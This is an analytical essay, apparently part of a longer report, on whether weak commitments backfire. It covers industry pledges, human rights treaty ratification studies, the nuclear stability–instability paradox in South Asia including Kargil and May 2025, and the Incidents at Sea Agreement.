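Whether a weak measure leaves people worse off also depends on how likely the stronger one was without it. Suppose again that a strict law is worth 10 and a pledge is worth 2, and ignore the cost of campaigning. If the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing without the pledge, the expected value is 5. With the pledge, people have 2 for certain and a chance of another 8, so they are worse off on average only if the law's chance of passing falls below 37.5 per cent.

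| Chance of the strict law without the pledge | Fall in that chance that cancels the pledge's benefit |
|---|---|
| 30% | 17.5 points |
| 50% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 5 points |
| 90% | 2.5 points |

If the law has less than a 20 per cent chance, the pledge can't do net harm by crowding it out, even if it eliminates that chance. The experiments don't provide the figures for this calculation, because a ten-point fall in public support might change a bill's prospects a lot or hardly at all. But a pledge is most likely to do harm when a strict law is close to passing, which is also when an industry has the strongest reason to offer one.

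## Human rights treaties and worse practices after ratification

A government can also use a weak agreement to quiet its critics. In 2002 the American lawyer Oona Hathaway reported that countries that had ratified human rights treaties often had worse records than otherwise expected. Scholars have argued ever since about whether the treaties contributed to those records.

Most of these treaties are weak agreements. The 1984 Convention Against Torture, for example, obliges members to outlaw torture and to report periodically to a committee of ten experts. But the committee can consider a complaint against a country only if that country has separately agreed to the complaints procedures. *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (Vreeland 2008) covers 122 dictatorships from 1984 to 1996. Of these, 38 ratified the convention and only five accepted the complaints procedures.

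### How ratification could make abuse cheaper

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, argues that joining a treaty both creates a legal duty and declares a government's position to the world. If nobody checks compliance, a government can get credit for the declaration and ignore the duty. Foreign governments and investors who might have pressed for reform may then apply less pressure, so the government faces fewer consequences for abuse. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, similarly suggest that governments can use treaties as a shield.

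Here, the treaty would give false assurance to outsiders, since the government knows what it intends and its prisoners suffer the consequences. This is close to crowding out, because signing the treaty takes the place of a more demanding reform.

Suppose that beating up opponents is worth 4 to a regime, and there is a 50 per cent chance that donors will respond by withdrawing aid worth 10. The expected loss is 5, so the regime holds back. If ratification reassures the donors and the chance drops to 20 per cent, the expected loss is only 2 and the regime goes ahead. But if ratification also lets victims sue, and their lawsuits cost the regime another 3, the total is 5 again and the regime holds back. On this reasoning, a treaty is most likely to do harm where it reassures foreigners but victims can't enforce it in local courts.

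A treaty's members may have bad human rights records because the treaty made abuse worse or because abusive governments found it easy to join. In the second case, their records would have been bad without the treaty. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui blur this distinction by calling it an indirect negative effect when a treaty fails to stop a government that was already becoming more repressive, even though such a treaty is useless rather than harmful. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two cases statistically.

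### Two large studies

Hathaway collected data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. She first compared average scores for years when countries had ratified a treaty with scores for years when they hadn't. She then controlled for other influences, including war, population, wealth, democracy, the country's score in the previous year and lasting differences between countries. The table shows some of her results. Higher scores are worse on every scale.

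| Treaty and measure | Average with ratification | Average without | After allowing for other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention, genocide (0–5) | 0.074 | 0.093 | Ratifiers worse |
| Convention Against Torture, torture (1–5) | 2.70 | 2.76 | No clear difference |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, unfair trials (1–4) | 2.15 | 2.42 | No clear difference |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, civil liberties (1–7) | 3.77 | 4.66 | No clear difference |
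| American Torture Convention, torture (1–5) | 3.26 | 2.96 | Ratifiers worse |
| European Convention on Human Rights, unfair trials (1–4) | 1.23 | 1.36 | Ratifiers worse |
| American Convention on Human Rights, civil liberties (1–7) | 3.22 | 3.80 | Ratifiers worse |

Hathaway found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices across all countries. Full democracies did somewhat better. Those that ratified scored better than expected on genocide and women's representation, but worse on torture.

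The results for the two best-known treaties are rather fragile. Ratifiers of the Convention Against Torture looked significantly worse only when Hathaway stopped allowing for lasting differences between countries, which suggests that countries prone to torture had joined. Ratifiers of the Genocide Convention looked significantly worse only when she allowed for those differences. She wrote that her findings did not necessarily mean that treaties lead to worse practices, and that she couldn't rule out a "perverse selection effect".

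Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999 and six United Nations treaties, including those on torture, racial discrimination and the rights of women and children. They scored each country from 1 to 5 on political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, using annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Countries that had ratified more of the treaties were more repressive, after allowing for wealth, democracy, population and past repression. Ratifying each of the six treaties was associated with more repression, although the result for the racial discrimination treaty could easily be chance.

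Guatemala is one of their examples. It had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

The same study found that countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the pattern a "paradox of empty promises", because campaigners can hold a government to a promise it never meant to keep. If they are right, a hollow treaty may still do some good, including in countries that haven't ratified it.

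Their evidence that ratification did harm weakened when they controlled for time. Adding a variable for the years after the Cold War cut the estimated effect of ratification by more than a third. When they controlled for each year separately and left out past repression, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the result may therefore have come from something that changed in many countries at once.

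### Why dictatorships that torture sign

Democracies mostly join the Convention Against Torture if they don't torture, but Vreeland found the reverse among dictatorships. On one of his two measures, no dictatorship free of torture ratified the convention between 1985 and 1996. Those with occasional torture ratified at 3.4 per cent a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8 per cent.

Vreeland attributes this pattern to dictatorships that allow several political parties. In a one-party state, people are often too frightened to oppose the regime, so it tortures less. Where other parties are legal, people test how much opposition the regime will tolerate, and some go too far. In Cameroon, average torture scores rose from 2.2 to 4.4 on Hathaway's scale after the government legalised other parties in 1992. But these parties also press for concessions, and signing a convention is an easy one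 to grant. Dictatorships with several parties made up 43 per cent of his observations before signing, yet they accounted for 29 of the 46 signatures. If he is right, torture and ratification go together because allowing several parties makes both more likely.

*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) offers an additional explanation. In its model, a dictator signs because he intends to break the convention and wants his opponents to know it. Signing exposes him to prosecution or extradition if he loses power, so only a ruler determined to stay would take the risk. His opponents infer that he is determined to stay, and they resist less.

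They tested this on 129 authoritarian regimes from 1985 to 1996. Regimes that later signed already tortured more than others, by about a third of a standard deviation on Hathaway's scale. At any given time, a signatory was about half as likely to fall as a comparable regime that never signed. Torture did not rise after signing. It fell slightly on Hathaway's scale, though the result was only marginally significant, and showed no clear change on another scale.

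On this account, the convention might still do harm by helping the worst torturers stay in office. Hollyer and Rosendorff warn, however, that their results do not show that signing caused rulers to stay in power longer, since determined rulers would probably last longer anyway. It is also uncertain how many dictators feared prosecution. Augusto Pinochet of Chile ratified the convention in 1988, and British police arrested him in London ten years later on a Spanish warrant. His arrest made the risk of prosecution obvious, but it came two years after the study's data end.

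Nobody is deceived in this model. The opposition understands the signature perfectly well, so any harm comes from accurate information rather than false assurance.

### How a simple comparison misleads

The invented figures below show average repression scores for two groups of countries, before and after the first group ratified a treaty. Higher scores again indicate worse repression.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
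|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifiers | 3.5 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| Non-ratifiers | 2.5 | 2.9 | +0.4 |

Before joining the treaty, ratifiers scored a full point worse than the countries that stayed out, which is a selection effect. Afterward, they scored 0.7 points worse. Their own scores worsened by 0.1, while scores in the countries that stayed out worsened by 0.4. If the ratifiers would otherwise have followed the same path, the treaty improved their scores by 0.3. Someone who looks only at the later scores, or only at the change among ratifiers, may blame the treaty instead.

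Countries that did not ratify may also be a poor guide to how ratifiers would have behaved without the treaty. In Vreeland's account, a dictatorship signs at about the time it legalises parties, which is also when torture tends to increase. Its human rights score would then get worse after ratification even if the treaty had no effect. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* models joining a treaty and violating it as linked choices that both depend on how well the country's courts work.

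Selection can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. Democracies that don't torture join readily, and a careless analyst could credit the treaty with their good behaviour.

### Better comparisons

Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks criticized Hathaway's method in 2003. They argued that ratification is one step in a long process, so a study that treats it as the decisive moment can miss changes that come earlier or much later. They also thought recorded abuse might rise when a country improves, because a more open country lets in more journalists and investigators.

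Hathaway had anticipated part of this. She had measured the treaty's influence by years since ratification, to allow for slow effects. She also pointed out that better reporting should make ratifiers look worse under nearly every treaty, but the bad results were concentrated in a few.

In a 2009 book, Beth Simmons argued that treaties are most likely to work where people have both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success. Citizens of stable democracies have less need of a treaty, and citizens of harsh dictatorships can't safely invoke one. In countries between these extremes, including those moving towards democracy, campaigners and lawyers can use a treaty in court and in public. She found that the Convention Against Torture reduced torture mainly in such countries. Torture is often already common there, which may be why a crude comparison makes the treaty look harmful.

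According to Vreeland, Eric Neumayer found in 2005 that the convention could have beneficial effects in democracies but seemed to increase violations in dictatorships. Vreeland responded that one first has to know why dictatorships join.

Other researchers have tried to compare each ratifier with a similar country that did not ratify. In 2010, Daniel Hill matched countries on characteristics such as wealth and democracy. He still found worse practices among members of the torture convention and the civil rights covenant, but better practices among members of the women's convention. However, equally rich and democratic countries can have very different reasons for staying out of a treaty.

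In 2013, Yonatan Lupu addressed this selection problem by estimating each government's general willingness to make commitments from the other treaties it had joined or avoided. He then compared ratifiers with non-ratifiers that seemed about equally willing to join. The women's convention still appeared to improve women's rights, while the torture convention and the civil rights covenant had no clear effect in either direction. The apparent harm disappeared in this comparison, which is good evidence that selection had produced at least some of it. But Lupu's method can't detect whether a government joined a particular treaty for a private reason, such as to placate a newly legal opposition.

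### Stricter monitors

All these studies rely on scores that coders derive from annual reports, and the reports have changed. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. A country that treats its prisoners exactly as it did in 1980 might therefore get a worse score today.

If monitors in the invented table became 0.4 points harsher on every country between the two dates, the non-ratifiers' behaviour did not change, and the ratifiers' behaviour improved by 0.3 even though their recorded score got worse.

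Fariss corrected for this by combining scores based on each year's reports, which coders rarely revise, with lists of events such as massacres and political executions, which researchers update as evidence emerges. He assumed that each country has a true level of respect for people's physical safety in each year, which nobody observes directly, and that every score or list is an imperfect measure of it. His model holds the standard behind the lists constant but allows the standard behind the report-based scores to shift from year to year. Under this model, torture scores that stay the same while killings become rarer imply that the monitors have become stricter.

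With this correction, average respect for human rights had improved since about 1980 instead of stagnating. Ratifiers of the Convention Against Torture had worse records than other states when the standard was assumed to be constant, but better records when it was allowed to change. This happened because ratifications accumulated while monitors were becoming stricter, so later years had both more ratifications and harsher scores. The explanation is consistent with Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's result, which weakened when they controlled for each year separately. In 2018 Fariss reported positive relationships for other human rights treaties as well.

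Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had tested for a different reporting bias, in which ratification itself attracts extra scrutiny. They took a random sample of 15 countries and, for those that had ratified the torture convention, compared State Department reports from three years before ratification, the year of ratification and three years after. They found no systematic increase in the number of words about torture or in the level of detail. This is some evidence against that bias, but it can't rule out a slow tightening of standards for every country.

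David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that Fariss's model gives great weight to rare mass killings and very little to more common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. When they replaced all the data on lesser abuses with random numbers, the model still produced the same improving trend. When they relaxed his assumptions so that every indicator could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Fariss defended his findings the following year.

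The objection matters a good deal for the torture convention, because a regime can stop mass killings while continuing to torture people. But it doesn't restore the older finding, because if standards did tighten, the uncorrected scores are biased against treaties even if Fariss's model overstates the improvement. Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park (2023) found evidence that standards had tightened in the reports themselves, but no sign that coders had become stricter in reading them. Fariss's positive correlation could still reflect selection effects, so it is weak evidence that treaties caused the improvement.

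Governments may also change their methods. Vreeland cites Darius Rejali's argument that foreign scrutiny gives regimes a reason to use tortures that leave few marks. This would be a kind of offsetting behaviour, and it might not appear in annual reports. In 2021, Anton Strezhnev, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons reanalysed two prominent studies to test the broader claim that governments respond to pressure over one abuse by switching to another. They concluded that the evidence for deliberate switching was weaker than it had seemed.

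### Does ratification earn credit?

The idea that treaties make abuse easier to get away with depends on outsiders rewarding governments for signing, and there is surprisingly little evidence that they do. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, reports that Simmons and others argue that Western governments would have no reason to reward obviously insincere signatures, and that nobody has shown that authoritarian states gain anything by signing. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite a study by Richard Nielsen and Simmons that found no sign that governments joining the torture convention received even praise from the State Department.

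Hathaway offers one small piece of evidence on the other side. While coding State Department reports on fair trials, she noticed that they seemed more lenient toward a country for a short time after it ratified a treaty. This looks like the first step in a claim of false assurance, but more lenient reports don't show that donors dropped their demands. The second step would require evidence that aid, trade or diplomatic pressure changed after ratification, and that abuse increased as a result.

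There is much better evidence that governments ratify human rights treaties for show than that ratification worsens their conduct. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer find in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that governments with very bad records ratify these treaties at rates similar to those with good ones. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite an estimate that 83 per cent of the torture convention's members violate some part of it in an average year and 42 per cent do so systematically. Some of these governments may have meant well and failed to control their police, but it is hard to believe that all of them did, particularly when so few dictatorships accepted the complaints procedures. A government can join for show without its conduct getting worse, however, and whether treaties have ever caused more abuse remains in dispute.

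Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) conducted the broadest review of the subject, gathering 224 studies of treaties in all fields and pooling the results of the 82 better ones. They too concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Any selection effects or shifting standards in the original human rights studies also affect the review's conclusion about human rights treaties, and finding that treaties failed to help is not evidence that they did harm.

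Hoffman and colleagues thought enforcement was the only design feature that might make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. But Hollyer and Rosendorff's model implies that harsher penalties could backfire in dictatorships, because a ruler who signed despite them would look even more determined to keep power. This would matter less if the penalties were severe and certain enough to stop him from torturing people, but no human rights treaty has come close to imposing such penalties.

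## The stability–instability paradox in nuclear rivalry

Students of nuclear strategy worry that real protection against the worst kind of war makes smaller wars more likely, which is known as the stability–instability paradox. If neither of two rivals will start an all-out war, each can attack the other on a small scale with little fear of escalation. This concern differs from the one about human rights treaties and interwar pacts, which critics suspect did harm because they protected people less than they seemed to.

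*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015, unpublished draft) traces the idea to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart in 1956. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the best-known version in a 1965 essay, writing that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance" (quoted in *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021). Robert Jervis developed the argument in the 1980s but came to doubt it, because a government that started a small war could never be sure of keeping it under control.

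During the Cold War the paradox mostly worried the Americans. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) reports that in 1955 NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, while the Soviet Union had nearly 30 in Eastern Europe and at least 60 more in its western regions. The United States threatened nuclear retaliation to make up the difference. But once Soviet weapons could devastate American cities, it was hard to believe that a president would start a nuclear war over West Germany. The American government responded by deliberately making escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a tripwire and put short-range nuclear weapons where NATO would have to use them or lose them if the Soviet army advanced.

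The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, and Kapur takes this as a sign that the American measures worked. But there would also have been no invasion if Soviet leaders had never wanted one, so the case is a poor test of the paradox.

### The calculation

Suppose a government could gain 5 by provoking its rival, perhaps by seizing a hilltop, but would lose 1,000 in an all-out war. If the provocation has a 1 per cent chance of leading to all-out war, the expected loss is 10 and the government holds back. The rivals then sign an agreement that cuts that chance to 0.4 per cent. The expected loss falls to 4, so the government goes ahead. The risk of war from provocations was nil before the agreement, because neither side provoked the other. With one provocation a year, it would now be about 4 per cent over ten years.

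The example's most important assumption is that the original threat deterred the government completely. If the government had sometimes provoked its rival anyway, the agreement would have made those provocations less dangerous. By the formula for offsetting behaviour, provocations would then have to become two and a half times as frequent to cancel a 60 per cent cut in the risk from each.

Opportunities also differ in value. Suppose the government gets one chance a year to provoke its rival, and the gain is equally likely to be any amount between zero and some maximum. It does so whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss, which is 10 before the agreement and 4 afterwards.

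| Largest possible gain | Chance of a provocation each year, before and after | Yearly risk of all-out war before | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0%, then 50% | None | 0.20% |
| 12 | 17%, then 67% | 0.17% | 0.27% |
| 20 | 50%, then 80% | 0.50% | 0.32% |
| 40 | 75%, then 90% | 0.75% | 0.36% |

Provocations become more common in every row, but the risk of all-out war rises only if the largest possible gain is below 14. The agreement is most likely to backfire between rivals that had almost never fought because they were afraid to. Between rivals that were already fighting regularly, it probably makes all-out war less likely, although the extra small conflicts still harm the people caught up in them.

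The calculation also assumes that the government knows the odds and can measure the value of a hilltop and the harm of a nuclear war on the same scale. It leaves out the rival's response, which may also change once all-out war seems less likely.

### Small wars and the fear of a large one

Kapur argues that the rival's response is crucial in South Asia. Pakistan wants to change the border in Kashmir, a territory that both countries claim, whereas India would accept the present line. Pakistan is also the weaker side. In the early 2000s it had about half as many active soldiers as India, and Kapur thinks India would have won a war lasting several months. If Pakistani leaders had been confident that a conventional war would not turn nuclear, they would have had good reason to leave India alone.

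In his account, Pakistan could risk small attacks because a full-scale war might well turn nuclear. This danger kept India from responding with full force and gave other governments a reason to mediate. Small conflicts therefore came from instability at the nuclear level, the reverse of Snyder's claim. This argument has a limit, since Pakistan would hardly dare to attack if the smallest border clash were likely to turn nuclear.

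Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. A weak state again gains 5 from a provocation. It would lose 100 if defeated in a full-scale conventional war and 1,000 in a nuclear war.

| | Full-scale war would almost certainly stay conventional | Full-scale war might well turn nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival responds with full-scale war | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that such a war turns nuclear | 0.4% | 20% |
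| Chance that the provocation ends in nuclear war | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Expected cost to the weak state | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| Does it provoke its rival? | No | Yes |

The provocation is equally likely to end in nuclear war in both columns. The weak state is more willing to provoke its rival where full-scale war is more dangerous, because the rival then avoids full-scale war.

Kroenig and Trager's formal model supports Snyder instead. In the model, a state that could destroy most of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack would be tempted to do so during a conventional war, and the rival, knowing this, would want to launch its weapons before losing them. Both sides foresee this, so they avoid conventional war. If both arsenals could survive an attack, neither side has a reason to strike first, and conventional war becomes less frightening. Kroenig and Trager concede that the result can reverse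 if nuclear war breaks out by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets worse. Fear of escalation may then restrain the stronger side and tempt the weaker one, much as Kapur describes, but they expect such cases to be exceptions.

In 2013 the political scientist Michael Cohen replied to Kapur that the paradox does explain South Asia, and that the region resembles Cold War Europe more than Kapur allowed. One weakness in Kapur's contrast is the assumption that the Soviet Union was clearly stronger in Europe. Kapur notes that later studies seriously questioned this. Cohen also argued that instability stops producing aggression in the long run, because leaders who have felt that nuclear war was imminent become more cautious. His examples are Nikita Khrushchev after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Pakistan's Pervez Musharraf after a ten-month military stand-off with India in 2002.

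Two leaders are not much evidence for a general rule, and Musharraf had other reasons for restraint. Kapur mentions growing international pressure over terrorism and a scandal over Pakistani sales of nuclear technology. A frightened leader's successors may also not share his caution. Cohen argued more convincingly that the two camps may be arguing about different things unless they say which probabilities they mean, since "a low risk of escalation" could refer to either column of the table.

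### Statistical tests

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states from across the international system. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons. As the paradox predicts, when both had them, the odds of war fell steeply, but the states seemed to take more risks in smaller disputes.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, point out that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a figure that came from a computational error. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, and no more or less likely to have smaller conflicts.

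There are too few cases for this to prove that nuclear weapons make no difference. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, with a combined 1,115 years of relations, compared with more than 513,000 for pairs without nuclear weapons. If a pair of ordinary rivals fought a war once in a thousand years, the same rate would produce only about one war among the nuclear pairs. Researchers could therefore learn very little from seeing one war or none.

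Bell and Miller did find more small conflicts where only one side had nuclear weapons. They thought the nuclear-armed states had acquired wider interests, rather than using their weapons as a shield against stronger opponents. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyses the data and finds this result less robust than they believed, partly because it relied on pooling every pair of states. Most such pairs have no quarrel that nuclear weapons could affect, and Bailo and Goldsmith give the example of Tanzania and Turkey.

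Kroenig and Trager avoided this problem by comparing nuclear states only with each other. They looked at the years from 1950 to 1992 and classed a pair as stable once each state had bombers or missiles that could reliably reach the other. A stable balance was associated with a 950 per cent higher probability of a dispute, or about ten times the probability under an unstable one. Their test is the closest of these to what Snyder wrote. But the sample contained only 46 disputes, some of them merely threats or shows of force, and a few hostile pairs could account for much of the result. The causation could also run the other way, because states are keenest to build missiles that can reach the rivals they expect to fight, though Kroenig and Trager say that their evidence points against this explanation.

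Counting only direct clashes may miss some of the effect. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found it significantly more common between nuclear states. This fits how the United States and the Soviet Union often armed opposite sides in other countries' wars, but they were also wealthy global rivals and might have done the same without nuclear weapons.

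Bailo and Goldsmith estimated how much three pairs of rivals would have fought if they had not both had nuclear weapons. They compared each pair with a weighted average of other rival pairs with similar histories of conflict. For India and Pakistan, the average was 57 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, and the rest two Latin American pairs.

| Pair | Year both had nuclear weapons | Conflict afterwards, relative to the comparison |
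|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Lower, but with only four years of data |

Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox, and scholars probably studied that pair so closely because it seemed to fit. The measure gives the years around 1999 a higher score than those around the wars of 1965 and 1971, although the earlier wars killed more people. This is because it counts every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same, and the 1990s had more clashes outside the wars. The result therefore shows that conflict became more frequent after 1990, not that wars became bloodier. Snyder would have expected roughly this, but an uprising that began in Indian Kashmir in the late 1980s could also explain it. Kapur attributes the uprising to decades of Indian misrule, although Pakistan later armed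 and trained the fighters.

### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early the next year, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and took up positions in the mountains near Kargil, above India's supply road to the north. Indian troops fought their way uphill to remove them. Unlike in 1965, India did not cross the line or attack elsewhere. Pakistan withdrew in July after President Clinton intervened.

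During the Kargil fighting in 1999, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, later told Kapur that Pakistan had felt much less threatened since the nuclear tests, and that the possibility of a conflict escalating had deterred India. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, told him that the generals had believed India "could not resort to conventional war" over Kashmir because of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith object that Bhutto was not in power in 1999, so her account is weak evidence about Kargil.

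War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, by Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College, gives a different explanation. The four generals who planned the operation apparently gave very little thought to nuclear weapons. They expected India to find every possible counterattack unattractive for ordinary military reasons. Musharraf had been proposing something similar for years, but the army and its civilian leaders rejected the idea until he took command in October 1998. Pegahi also doubts that nuclear weapons restrained India. About 1,500 Pakistanis crossed the line in 1999, compared with some 30,000 in 1965, so a smaller response was natural.

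The Indian evidence is no clearer. Kapur interviewed V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian army during the war, and in 2005 cited him as a source for the view that nuclear danger was one reason for India's caution. But Bailo and Goldsmith quote a later article in which Kapur reports Malik as saying that India stayed on its side of the line mainly to win international support. Šumit Ganguly rejected that explanation and inferred that Pakistan's arsenal was the main cause, though he admitted that no public statement proved it. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why there was no full-scale war.

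The danger may have been greater than either government realised. Writing during the 2002 crisis, Stephen Cohen says in *Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear War in South Asia* that the United States had persuasive evidence that Pakistan moved its nuclear weapons during the war. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, may have been surprised to hear this from Clinton. Pegahi, however, describes the weapons as not yet operational.

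Even the number of dead in the Himalayan fighting is uncertain. Kapur puts it above 1,000, the usual threshold for a war in statistical studies, while Pegahi gives about 700. The forces of two nuclear states had fought each other only once before, in a Chinese–Soviet border conflict in 1969. Which estimate a data set uses can therefore determine whether it contains any war between nuclear states.

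On the whole, Kargil supports the idea that nuclear weapons helped keep the war small, but it is much weaker evidence that they caused it.

### May 2025

Indian leaders drew their own lesson from Kargil. Malik told Kapur that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, India could do something similar. After an attack on its parliament in December 2001, India sent about 500,000 troops to the border, but withdrew them in autumn 2002 without attacking. In 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, Indian aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan.

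On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani Kashmir, saying it had targeted terrorist groups and not the Pakistani army. The two sides fought for four days, with air combat, drone attacks and missile strikes on air bases, before agreeing a ceasefire on 10 May.

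Pakistan's nuclear statements were ambiguous. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had said in April that the country would use nuclear weapons only if its existence was directly threatened. On the last morning of the fighting, the Pakistani military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear arsenal. Asif then denied that any meeting had taken place or was planned, and called nuclear use a very distant possibility.

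Indian leaders said the danger would not hold them back. Two days after the ceasefire the prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". India's most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, said later that month that there was a lot of room for conventional operations below the nuclear threshold. His Pakistani counterpart, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, said that neither side had moved towards nuclear use this time, but warned that a miscalculation was possible in a future crisis.

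Chauhan's reasoning is close to Snyder's. India seems to have become more willing to strike inside Pakistan as it grew more confident that Pakistan would not respond with nuclear weapons. In 2005 Kapur had expected this confidence to help India deter attacks, and noted that tensions had fallen as India became more confident. The events of 2025 suggest that it can also lead to wider fighting. But accurate missiles, cheap drones and public anger over the killings also made strikes more likely, and no one can say how India would have acted if it had been less confident.

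### From weapons to agreements

Most of this evidence concerns weapons. A treaty could have the same effect only if it made a government believe that its provocations were less likely to lead to all-out war. The table applies the earlier example, with a gain of 5 and a loss of 1,000, to agreements of different quality.

| Agreement | Chance of escalation that the government believes in | True chance | Does it provoke its rival? | Risk of all-out war from each provocation |
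|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | No | – |
| Weak, and nobody trusts it | 1% | 1% | No | – |
| Effective | 0.4% | 0.4% | Yes | 0.4% |
| Weak, but the government trusts it | 0.4% | 1% | Yes | 1% |

An effective agreement produces the paradox even though no one is deceived. A weak agreement that the government trusts is worse, because the government then accepts an average loss of 10 for a gain of 5. This false assurance arises only if a government stakes its survival on a promise it can't check.

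Governments seldom seem to take more nuclear risks because a weak agreement has reassured them. Deterrence works between states that distrust each other because each can see, at least roughly, that the other's weapons would survive an attack. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences may have added to that confidence, since it left both superpowers open to retaliation and satellites could check compliance. A vague declaration does not add to it. Historians still argue over whether the wider détente of the 1970s emboldened the Soviet Union.

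In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration, which promised policies to prevent both nuclear and conventional conflict. The Kargil operation was already under way, so the declaration can't have inspired it. According to Pegahi, the Pakistani army wanted to act partly because warmer relations with India threatened its hopes of winning Kashmir. The declaration may have made India less watchful, but Indian troops had been leaving their highest posts in winter for years.

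India and Pakistan also have a bounded agreement, one that rules out only the most serious acts. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. In May 2025 an Indian air marshal publicly denied rumours that India had struck a suspected nuclear storage site. The agreement might make a limited war feel a little safer, but there is no good evidence that it has encouraged one. Critics could raise a similar concern about a bounded agreement on AI.

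Whether greater nuclear security is desirable also depends on which state wants to change the borders. Kroenig and Trager warn that governments seeking a stable nuclear balance may get more conventional conflict. Kapur recommends arms control between a stronger state and a weaker, dissatisfied one, because a lower risk of escalation would remove the weaker state's protection. This advice looks less safe after May 2025, since the stronger state can also exploit a lower risk of escalation.

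## Rules for dangerous military encounters

Rival armed forces often meet without fighting, as when a destroyer shadows an aircraft carrier or a fighter flies close to a spy plane. Either side may make a mistake. Governments have tried to limit the danger with rules for such encounters and hotlines for use after an accident. Critics worry that these measures legitimise brinkmanship, either by making close encounters seem normal or by making leaders confident that they can stop a crisis in time. This is a small-scale version of the stability–instability paradox, involving close passes at sea rather than border wars.

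### Collisions, encounters and phone calls

The yearly risk that an accident starts a conflict is the number of encounters in a year, multiplied by the chance that each one causes a collision and the chance that a collision leads to fighting. Rules should make collisions less likely, and a hotline should make fighting less likely after a collision. The critics fear that both measures will lead to more encounters. The figures below are invented.

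| Situation | Encounters a year | Chance of a collision in each | Chance that a collision leads to fighting | Yearly risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Rules | 150 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.75% |
| Rules and a working hotline | 250 | 0.05% | 5% | 0.63% |
| Rules and a hotline nobody answers | 250 | 0.05% | 10% | 1.25% |

Commanders send the same number of patrols in the last two rows because they trust the hotline equally. If nobody answers it, the commanders' false assurance leaves both countries in more danger than they were without any rules.

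### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s Soviet and American crews regularly bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and practised attacks on them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes over an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. Four years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to stay well clear of each other and banned simulated attacks. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy refused. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, but each crew can see when the other breaks the rules, and officers from both navies meet regularly to discuss complaints.

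Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. The lower figure includes incidents in any extra encounters the agreement encouraged. If the agreement caused the fall, it made each encounter safer by more than enough to offset any increase in encounters.

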